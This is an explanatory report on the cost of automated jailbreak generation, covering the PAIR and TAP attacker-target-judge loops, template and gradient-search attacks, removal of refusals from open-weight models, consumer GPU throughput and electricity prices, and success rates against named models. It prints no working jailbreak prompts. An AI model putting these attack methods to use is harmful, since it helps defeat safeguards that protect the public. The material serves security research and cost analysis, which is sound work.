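# How consumer hardware and open-weight models change the cost of automated jailbreak generation

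## What is automated jailbreak generation, and what does an attacker pay for?

A jailbreak is a prompt, or a series of prompts, that gets an AI model to comply with a request its developer trained it to refuse, such as a request for help with fraud, malware or weapons. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. People have traded jailbreaks since ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and at first they wrote them by hand. Automated jailbreak generation uses software to write candidate prompts in bulk, try them on a model and keep the ones that work.

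The defences that jailbreaking software faces depend on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on its provider's servers, and users reach it through an app or an API, which lets other programs connect to it. An open-weight model has trained parameters (weights) that anyone can download and run. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Security Leaderboard* that providers of hosted models usually add layers of defence on top of the model's own training. One common layer is a classifier, a separate model that screens requests and answers and blocks harmful ones.

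None of these layers can stop someone who has downloaded the weights. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, basic techniques cheaply remove the trained refusals from an open-weight model, and whoever runs the model can switch off the other safeguards. The developer cannot patch a weakness in copies on other people's machines. Open-weight models are therefore easy to attack, and they are also useful for attacking hosted models.

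### Why trained refusals fail

The usual explanation of why jailbreaks work comes from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, July 2023), which proposed two ways in which safety training fails. The first is "competing objectives". A developer trains the same model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can make these aims conflict, so that refusing would mean disobeying a harmless-looking instruction or producing a very improbable continuation. The second is "mismatched generalization". Safety training covers a much narrower range of text than the model learns language from, so the model can understand a request in an unusual form that safety training never covered, and answer it instead of refusing.

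Wei and colleagues built attacks based on both principles and tested them on leading models at the time, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. The attacks succeeded on more than 96% of the harmful requests in the evaluation, including all 32 in a set drawn from the developers' own red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). They argued that making models larger would not fix the problem, because a larger model can follow more forms of request that safety training has missed.

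Developers have since trained their models against many of the 2023 tricks, but the second failure mode seems to persist in a subtler form. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports evidence of this from compound attacks, which combine techniques that a model can withstand one at a time. This helps attackers who use software, since a program can try combinations much faster than a person can.

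### Attacker, target and judge

The basic design of the software comes from Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, who set one language model to work against another. Their method, PAIR, is a loop of four steps:

1. An attacker model receives a harmful goal and writes a candidate, a prompt that might get the target to comply.
2. The target model, the one under attack, answers the candidate. Each such query is an attempt.
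3. A judge model scores the answer as a jailbreak or a failure.
4. After a failure, the candidate, the answer and the score go back to the attacker model, which writes a new candidate.

The loop stops when an attempt succeeds or the query budget runs out. In the main experiments, Chao and colleagues ran 30 of these conversations in parallel, each up to three rounds long, so each harmful request used at most 90 queries. No human takes part once the loop starts, and the attacker needs nothing from the target except its answers.

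Safety-trained models typically refuse to help with jailbreaking, so researchers use open-weight models without working refusals as attackers. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) removed the refusals from 22 models before comparing them as attackers. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) ran uncensored open-weight models on local graphics processors so that attacker refusals would not distort the results.

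### Three families of attack

Attacks differ a good deal in what they require. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) compares three families of attack by counting floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single arithmetic steps. It starts from the standard approximation that running a model with N parameters over L tokens takes about 2NL FLOPs.

Reworded templates need the least computation. The software inserts the harmful request into a fixed pattern, of the sort that Wei and colleagues catalogued in July 2023. This step takes almost no computation, and the only models that run are the target, which answers, and the judge, which scores the answer.

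Iterative rewriting covers the PAIR loop, published in October 2023, and the methods derived from it. The attacker pays for a run of the attacker model at each step and needs repeated access to the target, because each rewrite builds on the last refusal. A later variant, TAP (tree of attacks with pruning), grows a tree of candidate prompts and drops the weak branches.

Gradient search, which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced in July 2023, needs the weights of a model. It adds a string of tokens to the request and adjusts that string to minimise a loss,

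L = −log p(compliant opening | request + added string),

which is low when the model is likely to begin its answer by complying. To find promising changes, the software computes how the loss responds to each token, and that calculation runs through the model's internals. In the set-up of Ehghaghi and colleagues, each step tests 128 substitutions with a full run of the model for each, and the gradient costs about as much as three more. A hosted model's weights are not available, so the attacker has to search on a surrogate, an open-weight model that stands in for the real target, and hope that the result carries over.

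All three families are now three years old, and single templates, at least, are mostly obsolete as attacks on current frontier models. Franco tested six kinds of fixed disguise on two 2026 Anthropic models, with 46,956 attempts on each model, and confirmed harmful answers in 0.17% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Claude Fable 5.

In July 2026, Timm and colleagues at the research nonprofit FAR.AI found combinations of fixed techniques that reliably jailbroke xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none that jailbroke Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

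Iterative rewriting has kept more of its effectiveness than the templates have. The 2023 version of PAIR broke GPT-4 on 48% of requests and the open-weight model Vicuna on 88%. Success rates against the models Franco tested are much lower, but TAP still succeeded on 8.5% of harmful requests against Opus 4.8, 5.0% against Fable 5 and 8.8% against the newer Fable 5.1, usually within one or two rounds of refinement. Newer models are not always harder to break, since a single persuasive rewording, with no feedback, also worked on 7.6% of requests against Fable 5.1 but only 0.4% against Fable 5.

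Zou and colleagues used gradient search on surrogate models to attack hosted models such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM-2. Those hosted models are now several generations old, so the attack's success rates against them are poor evidence about the hosted models of 2026.

### The five costs

An attacker pays for five things: generating candidates, querying the target, judging the answers, human labour, and the expected loss from being detected.

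The attacker model, or a gradient search in some methods, generates the jailbreak prompts. This step doesn't require contacting the target's provider, so it can run on any machine that can hold the attacker model.

When an attacker queries a hosted model, the provider's servers do the computing and the attacker pays the provider's price per token, regardless of what hardware the attacker owns. Fees also depend on the method. Chao and colleagues report that PAIR needed about 24 queries for each success against GPT-4, while their gradient-search runs used around 256,000 evaluations of an open-weight target for each request. That many evaluations would be expensive at API prices, but on the attacker's own machine they mostly take time and electricity.

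Judging whether a jailbreak succeeded is hard to automate. Early work often counted an answer as a success if it opened compliantly. That no longer works, as FAR.AI's Adam Gleave explains in Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, because some models now learn to sound helpful while leaving out the dangerous content. Better judges still make mistakes. Timm and colleagues combined three automated scores and checked them against human labels on 600 answers. The combination wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless answers and missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. When Franco required four out of five judge models to agree, only 15.5% of the successes flagged during PAIR attacks on Opus 4.8 were confirmed.

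A weak judge thus leads the attacker to throw out working prompts or keep useless ones. These errors do less harm if someone checks every prompt at the end. When Panfilov and colleagues changed the judge in PAIR but kept the same attacker model, a better judge was better at picking the single best prompt but did not raise the success rate over all 25 tries.

Human labour was the main expense when people wrote jailbreaks by hand, and it still is against well-defended systems. The AI Security Institute describes two tests, on models released six months apart, in which an expert looked for a jailbreak that would work across requests about biological misuse. The first took 10 minutes and used a publicly known weakness, while the second took more than seven hours and required a new technique. Automation reduces this labour, but skill still helps. Timm and colleagues found 385 reliable jailbreaks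 for Grok 4.5 among 500 candidates when an experienced red-teamer chose the combinations, compared with 63 among 1,000 when the combinations were chosen at random.

Of the attacker's expenses and risks, detection has the least evidence behind it. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the companion piece to *AI Security Leaderboard*, mentions in passing that an attacker who tries several models may "make enough noise for security people to catch them", but gives no figure for the risk. In principle, the expected loss is the chance of being caught times what the attacker would then lose, which could include an account, the work done so far and perhaps their freedom. This loss grows with repeated attempts. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of being flagged, then over 90 attempts, the most that PAIR used on one request, the chance of being flagged at least once would be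 1 − 0.99⁹⁰, or about 60%. The 1% is invented for illustration and isn't an estimate of how often providers detect attempts.

### Why a success rate is not a price

Most studies report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. Ehghaghi and colleagues object that this rate doesn't measure the attacker's effort. They imagine two models that receive a request for a defamatory article. One complies at once, while the other refuses nine times and complies on the tenth attempt. With a budget of ten queries, the attack success rate is 100% for both, although the second model took ten times as many queries to break.

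Their remedy comes from older parts of computer security, where engineers rate a system by its work factor, the effort an adversary must spend to break it. A lock or cipher is good enough if breaking it takes more effort than the prize is worth, even if it couldn't resist unlimited effort. For a language model, the work factor is the amount of computation an attack needs to succeed on, say, half of the requests.

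FLOPs are a fair common measure for the computing, but they cover only the first three of the five costs, and for a hosted target the query fee replaces part of them. Human hours and the risk of arrest do not come in FLOPs at all. A rough formula for the price of one jailbreak that includes everything would be

cost ≈ (g + q + j) / s + H + D,

where g, q and j are the costs of generating one candidate, sending it to the target and judging the answer, s is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, H is human labour and D is the expected loss from detection. It is rough because s changes from round to round as the attacker model learns from refusals, and because D rises with the number of attempts. Still, it helps to locate the effect of a home computer. Local hardware lowers g, and it lowers j if the judge runs locally too. It does nothing to q. It affects s only through the quality of the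 attacker model it can run. How large the saving is depends on the share of g and j in the whole, which is a question for measurement.

### One answer or a reusable key

The price also depends on what the attacker gets. A prompt that draws out one harmful answer may be worth very little, while a universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain and can be reused. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) explain in *Constitutional Classifiers* why this difference matters. Making a chemical weapon, for instance, involves many steps and many questions, and a non-expert cannot tell a correct answer from a wrong one. To provide serious help, a jailbreak must therefore reliably produce detailed answers to nearly all the questions. Timm and colleagues count a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one domain.

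Reusable jailbreaks are much cheaper per request than one-off jailbreaks, which require a new search every time. If a universal jailbreak costs U to find and serves k requests, the search costs U/k per request, and each further request needs only a query or so. IT Brief New Zealand reports that Anthropic has noted the lack of an agreed scale for jailbreak severity and proposed one with four scores, including breadth.

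Results for Claude Fable 5 differ greatly between the two kinds of jailbreak. Franco's software obtained 620 confirmed harmful answers from the model, while Timm and colleagues tested 1,500 candidates and found no universal jailbreak. These results are compatible because Franco's software mostly searched afresh for each request, and failed on the large majority, whereas Timm and colleagues tested whether one fixed construction would work across a whole domain. They also left out iterative methods because of the expense, so an attacker who spent more may well find a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. The AI Security Institute, which uses human experts, had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested by December 2025.

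## What can a consumer machine run, and how fast?

The cost of generating a candidate jailbreak at home depends on which attacker model the computer can hold and how many tokens that model produces per second. Both depend largely on memory. The model has to fit in it, and memory bandwidth (the amount of data the memory can deliver each second) limits how fast the model can answer a single request.

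Two kinds of consumer hardware are common for this work. One is a PC with a gaming graphics card (GPU) that has its own fast memory, such as the 32 GB on Nvidia's RTX 5090. The other is a machine like Apple's Mac Studio, whose CPU and GPU share a much larger memory.

### How much memory a model needs

The space that a model's weights take up is simple to work out:

memory for weights = number of parameters × bytes per parameter.

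Developers often release weights at 16 bits, or 2 bytes, per parameter. At that precision, a model with 32 billion parameters needs 64 GB, twice the memory of an RTX 5090. Users can shrink the model with quantization, which rounds each weight to fewer bits. At 4 bits, or half a byte, per parameter, the same model takes about 16 GB.

The rounding does a little damage. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (Knoop and Holtmann, 2026) compared 16-bit and 4-bit versions of two small models. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B lost about 2 percentage points on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics, and Google's Gemma 3 12B lost about 4. None of the paper's tests involved open-ended writing, which an attacker model does, so the loss there could be different.

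Besides the weights, memory must hold the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for every token of the conversation so far. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calculated in August 2025 how large a model one gaming card can hold. It allowed 0.54 bytes per parameter for 4-bit weights, about 6.6 GB of cache for a conversation of 8,000 tokens, and 2 GB for other software. On those assumptions, an RTX 5090 can hold a model of about 40 billion parameters, and the older RTX 4090, with 24 GB, can hold one of about 27 billion.

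Longer answers leave less memory for the model. Epoch notes that reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, can average 20,000 tokens per answer. At that length the cache would grow to about 15 GB, and by the same arithmetic an RTX 5090 could hold a model of only about 25 billion parameters. A jailbreak search also needs a judge model, which has to share the memory unless the attacker uses one model for both jobs.

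### Why a single request is slow

For each token that a model writes, the processor has to fetch every weight that the model uses. Fetching the weights takes longer than doing the arithmetic on them. In ordinary generation, a single request therefore cannot run much faster than

tokens per second = memory bandwidth / size of the active weights.

The RTX 5090 has a memory bandwidth of about 1.8 terabytes per second. If it must read 16 GB of weights for each token, it can generate at most about 110 tokens per second.

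Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which must fit in memory whole but use only some of their weights, the active ones, for each token. This lets a large model run nearly as fast as a small one. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, for example, has 400 billion parameters but uses 17 billion per token. At 4 bits per parameter, it takes up about 200 GB of memory, but the processor reads only about 8.5 GB for each token.

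Measurements on a cheaper card fit this pattern fairly well. *Energy Efficiency of Locally Deployed LLMs* (Zähl, Dalipaj and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models of up to 7 billion parameters on an RTX 4060 Ti with 16 GB of memory. Each model received 15 prompts, one at a time, and the set was repeated three times. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 wrote 57 tokens per second, half the speed of the 3-billion version, which wrote 115 and is a bit less than half the size. The pattern breaks down for tiny models. The half-billion version is six times smaller than the 3-billion one but ran only about three times as fast, at 329 tokens per second, probably because fixed delays take up a larger share of the time when there is so little data to fetch.

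Zähl and colleagues also cite earlier work in which lowering the processor's clock speed barely slowed generation, as one would expect if the processor spends most of its time waiting for memory.

### Why many requests at once are cheap

An attacker who generates candidates in bulk can get far more out of the same card by batching, or running many requests together. The processor fetches a weight once and uses it for every request in the batch. Total output per second (throughput) rises steeply as the batch grows, until the processor reaches its arithmetic limit or the requests' separate caches fill the memory.

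Knoop and Holtmann measured this in January 2026 on three gaming cards from Nvidia's RTX 50 series, using 4-bit models. The results below come from their short-text test, which used prompts and answers of about 256 tokens each. The last column shows the time until the first token appears.

| Card | Model | Requests at once | Tokens per second, total | Tokens per second, per request | Wait (seconds) |
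|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | Qwen3-8B | 32 | 2,677 | 84 | 0.08 |
| RTX 5090 | Qwen3-8B | 64 | 4,678 | 73 | 0.13 |
| RTX 5090 | Qwen3-8B | 128 | 6,894 | 54 | 0.18 |
| RTX 5090 | gpt-oss-20B | 32 | 3,305 | 103 | 0.11 |
| RTX 5090 | gpt-oss-20B | 64 | 4,844 | 76 | 0.20 |
| RTX 5060 Ti | Qwen3-8B | 32 | 1,249 | 39 | 0.21 |
| RTX 5060 Ti | Qwen3-8B | 128 | 2,114 | 17 | 0.62 |
| RTX 5060 Ti | gpt-oss-20B | 32 | 488 | 15 | 7.6 |
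| RTX 5060 Ti | gpt-oss-20B | 64 | 488 | 8 | 22.4 |

On the RTX 5090, going from 32 to 128 requests raised the total output of Qwen3-8B about 2.6 times, but each answer came out a third more slowly. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, shown in the bottom two rows, barely fits on the 16 GB card. Doubling the number of requests there tripled the wait without adding output, presumably because there was no room for more caches and the extra requests had to queue.

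The table also shows that a mixture of experts can run faster than a smaller model that uses all of its parameters for every token. On the RTX 5090, gpt-oss-20B, a mixture of experts, ran about twice as fast as Gemma 3 12B, which reached 1,571 tokens per second at 32 requests.

Waiting hardly matters to someone who leaves a search running overnight. In iterative rewriting, the rounds within one conversation can't run as a batch, but separate conversations can. PAIR runs 30 conversations in parallel, close to the 32 requests in the table.

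Long prompts are a bigger problem than long waits. When Knoop and Holtmann ran Qwen3-8B on an RTX 5090, it produced 411 tokens per second with eight simultaneous requests and prompts of 8,192 tokens, and 94 tokens per second with four requests and prompts of 32,000 tokens. The GPU has to process the whole prompt before it generates anything, and a long conversation takes up memory that other requests could use. If an attack feeds every earlier attempt back to the attacker model, the prompt grows with each round, so tests with short prompts will overstate the attack's speed.

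For small models, the RTX 5060 Ti is better value than the RTX 5090. At list prices of $500 and $2,000, the RTX 5060 Ti gave about 4,200 tokens per second per $1,000 and the RTX 5090 about 3,400. The RTX 5090 is worth the extra money mainly because larger models fit on it.

### How much electricity it takes

Knoop and Holtmann found that gpt-oss-20B used 42 watt-hours per million tokens at 32 requests on an RTX 5090. That much electricity costs half a cent at the American commercial rate of 12 cents per kilowatt-hour. At 64 requests, energy use fell to 25 watt-hours per million tokens.

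These figures divide the energy by output tokens only. The card processed an equal number of prompt tokens in the same time, so counting both would halve the figures. They also cover only the graphics card. Knoop and Holtmann estimate that the rest of the computer and its cooling add 20 to 40%.

Generating each token takes much more electricity without batching. In the test by Zähl and colleagues, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 used 2.48 joules per token, or about 690 watt-hours per million tokens. Qwen3-8B, a model of similar size, used 17 watt-hours per million on the RTX 5060 Ti with 128 requests at once. The two cards drew about the same power, between 115 and 130 watts, but the RTX 5060 Ti produced nearly 40 times as many tokens with it. Newer hardware explains a little of that difference, but most of it must come from batching.

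The number of bits per weight and the batch size can affect energy use per token more than the class of hardware does. In *This Is Taking Too Long*, Krupp, Banwari and colleagues (2026) ran a 16-bit version of the 7-billion-parameter Mistral on six types of data-centre GPU, in batches of eight. It used roughly 1,000 watt-hours per million tokens on each, more than the gaming card used with one request at a time.

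A price per token also doesn't account for how many tokens an answer takes. Zähl and colleagues ran the 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 with reasoning on and off. The energy per token was nearly the same, but the average answer took four times as much energy with reasoning on because it was much longer.

### What the largest open-weight models need

The best open-weight models are far too big for a gaming card. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, from July 2025, has about a trillion parameters. By Epoch's rule of 0.54 bytes per parameter, its weights alone take 540 GB at 4 bits, enough to fill 17 RTX 5090s. Four of Nvidia's H200 data-centre cards, with 140 GB each, could hold the weights but would have almost no memory left for the cache, so a usable system needs more than four.

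Someone with less memory can quantize the model more heavily or keep part of it in the computer's ordinary memory. Epoch warns that heavier quantization tends to reduce quality and that using ordinary memory tends to slow the model down.

A Mac Studio with 512 GB of shared memory comes closest to running such models at home. *Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants* (Leitch, 2026) used one in April 2026 to compare open-weight models with hosted ones on 53 tests that required turning a passage of text into a structured diagram of causes and effects. The best local model, Kimi K2.5 compressed to about 3 bits per parameter, passed 77% of the tests. The hosted models passed between 75% and 89%, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest.

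The overall score somewhat overstates the local model's ability. Kimi K2.5 did as well as the hosted models at extracting a diagram from a text, but it passed one of the eight tests that required updating an existing diagram without losing what was already there. GPT-5.1 passed all eight. Iterative jailbreak rewriting is much more like updating than extraction, because the attacker model revises a text in light of new information, but a test about diagrams is only weak evidence about jailbreaks.

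The Mac was also slow. Kimi K2.5 took an average of 150 seconds per test, while Gemini 2.5 Flash took 17. At that pace, a Mac Studio would finish about 580 answers a day. Leitch ran one request at a time, so batching would probably improve on this, but a home user still has to choose between a fast small model and a slow large one. The large model may also be getting harder to run at home, since Apple no longer lists the 512 GB version of the Mac Studio.

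### How far behind the frontier local models are

Whether a small model is good enough depends on how it compares with the models it attacks. In August 2025, Epoch compared the best open-weight models that fit on one gaming card with frontier models, the most capable of any kind at the time. It drew a trend line through each group's scores and measured the average gap between the lines in months. The small models trailed by about 7 months on two exam-style benchmarks, 6 months on a composite index and 12 months on LM Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers.

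LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B is a typical case. It scored 74% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, when it came out in July 2025. OpenAI's o1 had reached 75% in December 2024, and by July 2025 xAI's Grok 4 had scored 87%.

Epoch cautions that developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. The 12-month lag on LM Arena is consistent with this, because user votes are harder to tune for than a fixed benchmark, although they have their own biases.

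These lags and the speeds above often apply to different models. Epoch's estimate describes the best models that fit on a card, and many of those are slow because they have around 32 billion parameters and use all of them for every token. Even with two RTX 5090s, Knoop and Holtmann got only 631 tokens per second from Gemma 3 27B at 32 requests. Mixture-of-experts models are faster but somewhat less capable. On GPQA Diamond, gpt-oss-20B scored 62% and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 mixture scored 71%.

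Epoch's *Open-weight models* page lists no newer estimate for consumer cards. If the lag is still 6 to 12 months, a single gaming card in December 2026 can run a model that matches the benchmark performance of frontier models from some point between December 2025 and June 2026.

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models of any size lagged behind hosted models by three months on average. In May 2026 it estimated a lag of four months for the period since January. For that estimate it used a lenient test, counting an open model as caught up unless the older hosted model was significantly better. When Epoch required the open model to score higher, the lag was six months. Epoch says both numbers may be too low because open models do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't prepare for, and leading companies don't always release their best models.

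The lag in hacking skills seems to be a little longer. The AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in July 2026 that the best open-weight model trailed by 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it had measured earlier. In October 2026, Epoch estimated a lag of 6 to 7 months, with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the leading open-weight model.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) see open models catching up faster. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, they divided the history of language models into three eras and measured how long open models took to match the first leading hosted model of each. They conclude that this time halves with each era. In the reasoning era, which began with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024, open models took 8.5 months. In the current era of AI agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six.

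This doesn't contradict Epoch, whose measured lag grew slightly over the same period. Cloutier and colleagues measured how long it took to catch up with one fixed model, while Epoch compares open models with a frontier that keeps moving. Cloutier and colleagues are also wary of their own scores. Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on their combined benchmark, but they still prefer Fable for daily work. Another problem, raised by the newsletter Interconnects, is that Epoch's index tests models in simple, standardized set-ups instead of the coding tools developers train them to use.

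The four-month lag applies to models that need a server or at least a Mac with very large memory, which most home users don't have. For an attacker with one gaming card, a lag of 6 to 12 months is a better estimate.

### What a million tokens costs

Suppose an attacker model runs at 1,500 tokens per second on an RTX 5090. That is close to what Gemma 3 12B managed with short texts and 32 requests at once. It is also within the range that Knoop and Holtmann measured for Qwen3-8B with prompts of about 2,000 tokens, which was 1,304 tokens per second at 32 requests and 1,683 at 64. In a day the machine produces

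1,500 × 86,400 ≈ 130 million tokens,

or about 260,000 texts of 500 tokens each, though nothing guarantees that any of them works as a jailbreak.

If the whole computer draws 700 watts, it uses 16.8 kilowatt-hours of electricity a day. That costs about $2.00 at 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, or about €5 at €0.30, the European household price that Zähl and colleagues use. The 700-watt estimate is on the high side, since it adds 40% for the rest of the computer to the 495 watts that the card drew while running gpt-oss-20B.

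A $2,500 card that lasts three years works out to $2.28 per day. That brings the total to about $4.30 per day, or 3.3 cents per million output tokens. Knoop and Holtmann, who wrote the hardware off over two years, got a similar result of 2 to 9 cents.

The next table compares this with hosted models, using the January 2026 prices that Knoop and Holtmann list. Providers charge for prompts as well as answers, so the prices shown are for prompts and answers of equal length.

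| Way of generating | Per million output tokens | 130 million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Own card, electricity only | $0.016 | $2 |
| Own card, running nonstop | $0.033 | $4.30 |
| Own card, one hour a day | $0.44 | $57 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | $0.375 | $49 |
| GPT-5 nano | $0.45 | $58 |
| GPT-5 mini | $2.25 | $292 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $30 | $3,900 |

The first row applies to people who already own a suitable card for gaming, who can generate bulk text nearly for free. Someone who buys the card for this purpose has to keep it busy to bring down the cost per token. If it runs one hour a day, it costs as much per token as GPT-5 nano and takes 24 days to produce the same 130 million tokens.

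Knoop and Holtmann report that running a model at home is 40 to 230 times cheaper than using budget hosted models, counting only electricity as the home cost. With the card and the rest of the computer included, running the model at home in this example is 11 to 14 times cheaper if the card runs constantly. The saving over Claude Opus 4.5 is far larger, but no model that fit on a gaming card was as good in January 2026.

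Hosted prices may have risen or fallen since then. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price of a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. But Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimated in June that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year and supply only three- to fourfold, which would tend to push prices up.

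An attacker can also rent a card. Knoop and Holtmann ran all their tests on gaming cards rented through Vast.ai, a marketplace where owners hire out their machines. At 1,500 tokens per second, a card produces 5.4 million tokens an hour, so an illustrative rent of 50 cents an hour would mean 9 cents per million tokens and $12 for a full day. Renting at that rate would cost nearly three times as much as owning a card that runs continuously, but much less than buying one for a search that takes a day or two. At that rent, $2,500 would pay for 5,000 hours, or about seven months of continuous use.

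## How much does it cost to find a jailbreak, and which part does local hardware make cheaper?

A busy gaming card can write candidate jailbreaks for about 3 cents per million tokens, but how much this saves depends on what the rest of the attack costs. In 2026, Ehghaghi and colleagues counted the computation needed to break small open-weight models, and Timm and colleagues estimated the dollar cost of breaking leading hosted models.

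### Counting computation

By the rule of 2 × parameters × tokens, an 8-billion-parameter model that writes a 250-token answer performs

2 × 8 billion × 250 = 4 trillion FLOPs, or 4 TFLOPs.

Ehghaghi and colleagues add up such runs for every attempt, with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 as the attacker model in PAIR. Gradient search takes far more compute than PAIR or templates. Each step runs the target about 131 extra times. These runs cover only about 100 tokens each, but for an 8-billion-parameter target they add up to about 210 TFLOPs per step, roughly 50 times the compute needed to write the answer.

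The judge is an 8-billion-parameter model that reads around 2,000 tokens each time. By the same rule, that takes 32 TFLOPs, eight times as much as the target's answer. But the attack that used the least computation took only 8.2 TFLOPs in total, less than a single judgement should take. The totals seem to count the judge at about a quarter of what the formula gives, so they may be too low by up to a factor of four. Even an error that large hardly matters to an attacker, because the attacks take so little computation.

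To compare attacks, the researchers draw a risk-compute curve. They let an attack make up to ten attempts on each harmful request and stop at the first success. For each number of attempts allowed, they plot the share of requests on which the attack has succeeded (the risk) against the average compute spent per request. They then find the compute needed to reach 50% risk. That figure averages over all requests, including those on which the attack failed, so the compute per successful jailbreak at that point is about twice as high.

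The table gives the compute needed to reach 50% risk, in TFLOPs per request, on HarmBench, a set of 200 harmful requests. The success rate after ten attempts is in brackets.

| Target model | Templates | PAIR | Gradient search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu3-8B after SFT | 52 (50%) | not reached (42%) | not reached (31%) |
| Tulu3-8B after DPO | 41 (67%) | 80 (75%) | 521 (52%) |
| Tulu3-8B after RLVR | 26 (90%) | 72 (79%) | 504 (54%) |
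| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 8 (99%) | 16 (99%) | 20 (99%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23 (94%) | 39 (97%) | 400 (73%) |
| Qwen3-4B | 21 (86%) | 31 (98%) | not reached (36%) |
| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 25 (83%) | 45 (75%) | 189 (67%) |

The first three rows show one model after each of three successive training stages. SFT (supervised fine-tuning) trains it on example answers, DPO (direct preference optimization) on pairs of better and worse answers, and RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards) on tasks whose answers a program can check. The model was hardest to break after SFT and lost some of that resistance in the later stages. After DPO, gradient search took about 13 times as much computation as templates to reach 50% risk, and it succeeded less often.

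Extra safety training had mixed effects too. Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, a version of Qwen3-4B with additional training against harmful requests in ordinary language, resisted PAIR better than the original. But gradient search, which adds odd strings of tokens that such training doesn't cover, succeeded on 67% of requests to the SafeRL model, compared with 36% for the original. The amount of computation needed also depends on the subject. On the SafeRL model, reaching 50% risk with templates took about five times as much for harassment as for cybercrime.

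Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that larger models resist gradient search much better than small ones but gain little protection against templates. Their success rates support this better than their compute figures do. The success rate of gradient search fell from 99% on the half-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 to 73% on Qwen2.5-7B, while that of templates fell from 99% to 94%. Gradient search also took 20 times as much computation on the larger model, but that model is about 15 times the size, so each run takes about 15 times as much computation whether or not the model resists. With templates, much of the computation goes to the judge, which stays the same size whatever the target, so the total was bound to rise more slowly.

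The PAIR figures are probably too favourable to the attacker. In one example from the paper, the harmful goal was to download pirated files without getting caught. After ten rounds, the attacker model was asking how to share open-source software efficiently, and the judge scored the target's harmless answer as a jailbreak. The judge receives only the latest prompt and answer, so it cannot check whether the prompt still matches the original goal. If such errors are frequent, a real jailbreak takes more computation than the table suggests.

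### From computation to hours and cents

On a graphics card that performs 100 TFLOPs per second, reaching 50% risk on Tulu3-8B after DPO would take 0.4 seconds per request with templates, 0.8 seconds with PAIR and 5.2 seconds with gradient search. That speed is a modest assumption for a modern card running a language model at full efficiency.

The actual runs were much slower. Ehghaghi and colleagues used an Nvidia L40S, a data-centre card with 48 GB of memory. A run over all 200 requests, with up to ten attempts on each, took 30 to 60 minutes with templates or PAIR (9 to 18 seconds per request) and 3 to 10 hours with gradient search (54 to 180 seconds per request).

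The two sets of figures differ partly because the runs continued past the 50% point and used all ten attempts on the hardest requests. The researchers also acknowledge that FLOPs leave out practical limits such as memory bandwidth. An 8-billion-parameter model at 16 bits has 16 GB of weights, which limits an RTX 5090 to about 110 tokens per second. A 250-token answer therefore takes more than two seconds, although the arithmetic alone would take only 0.04 seconds at the assumed speed. Batching closes much of this gap, but the rounds of a single PAIR conversation can't be batched together.

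Even at the real speeds, the electricity costs little. If the computer draws 700 watts and electricity costs 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, an hour of PAIR costs about 8 cents and ten hours of gradient search cost 84 cents. PAIR succeeded on 75% of the 200 requests and gradient search on 52%, so each jailbreak of the DPO model would cost less than a tenth of a cent with PAIR and less than a cent with gradient search. Renting a card at an assumed $1 an hour would raise the cost per jailbreak to about 0.7 cents with PAIR and 10 cents with gradient search.

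Ten steps is a very short gradient search. It tests only 1,280 substitutions, compared with about 256,000 in the 2023 runs by Chao and colleagues. At the slowest speed measured on the L40S, a search 200 times as long would take about ten hours per request and would again use about 84 cents of electricity. An attacker who wanted answers to hundreds of requests would run out of time well before money.

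All of these attacks targeted small open-weight models with no filters around them. A hosted model may be harder to break, and the attacker has to pay the provider's prices for its computation.

### What a hosted target costs

Timm and colleagues tested 1,500 candidate jailbreaks on leading hosted models in the weeks of 29 June and 13 July 2026. They generated 1,000 at random, and an experienced red-teamer supplied the other 500. The candidates combined building blocks from a set of 67, such as role-play framings, false claims of authority and text encodings. More than 100 million combinations were possible.

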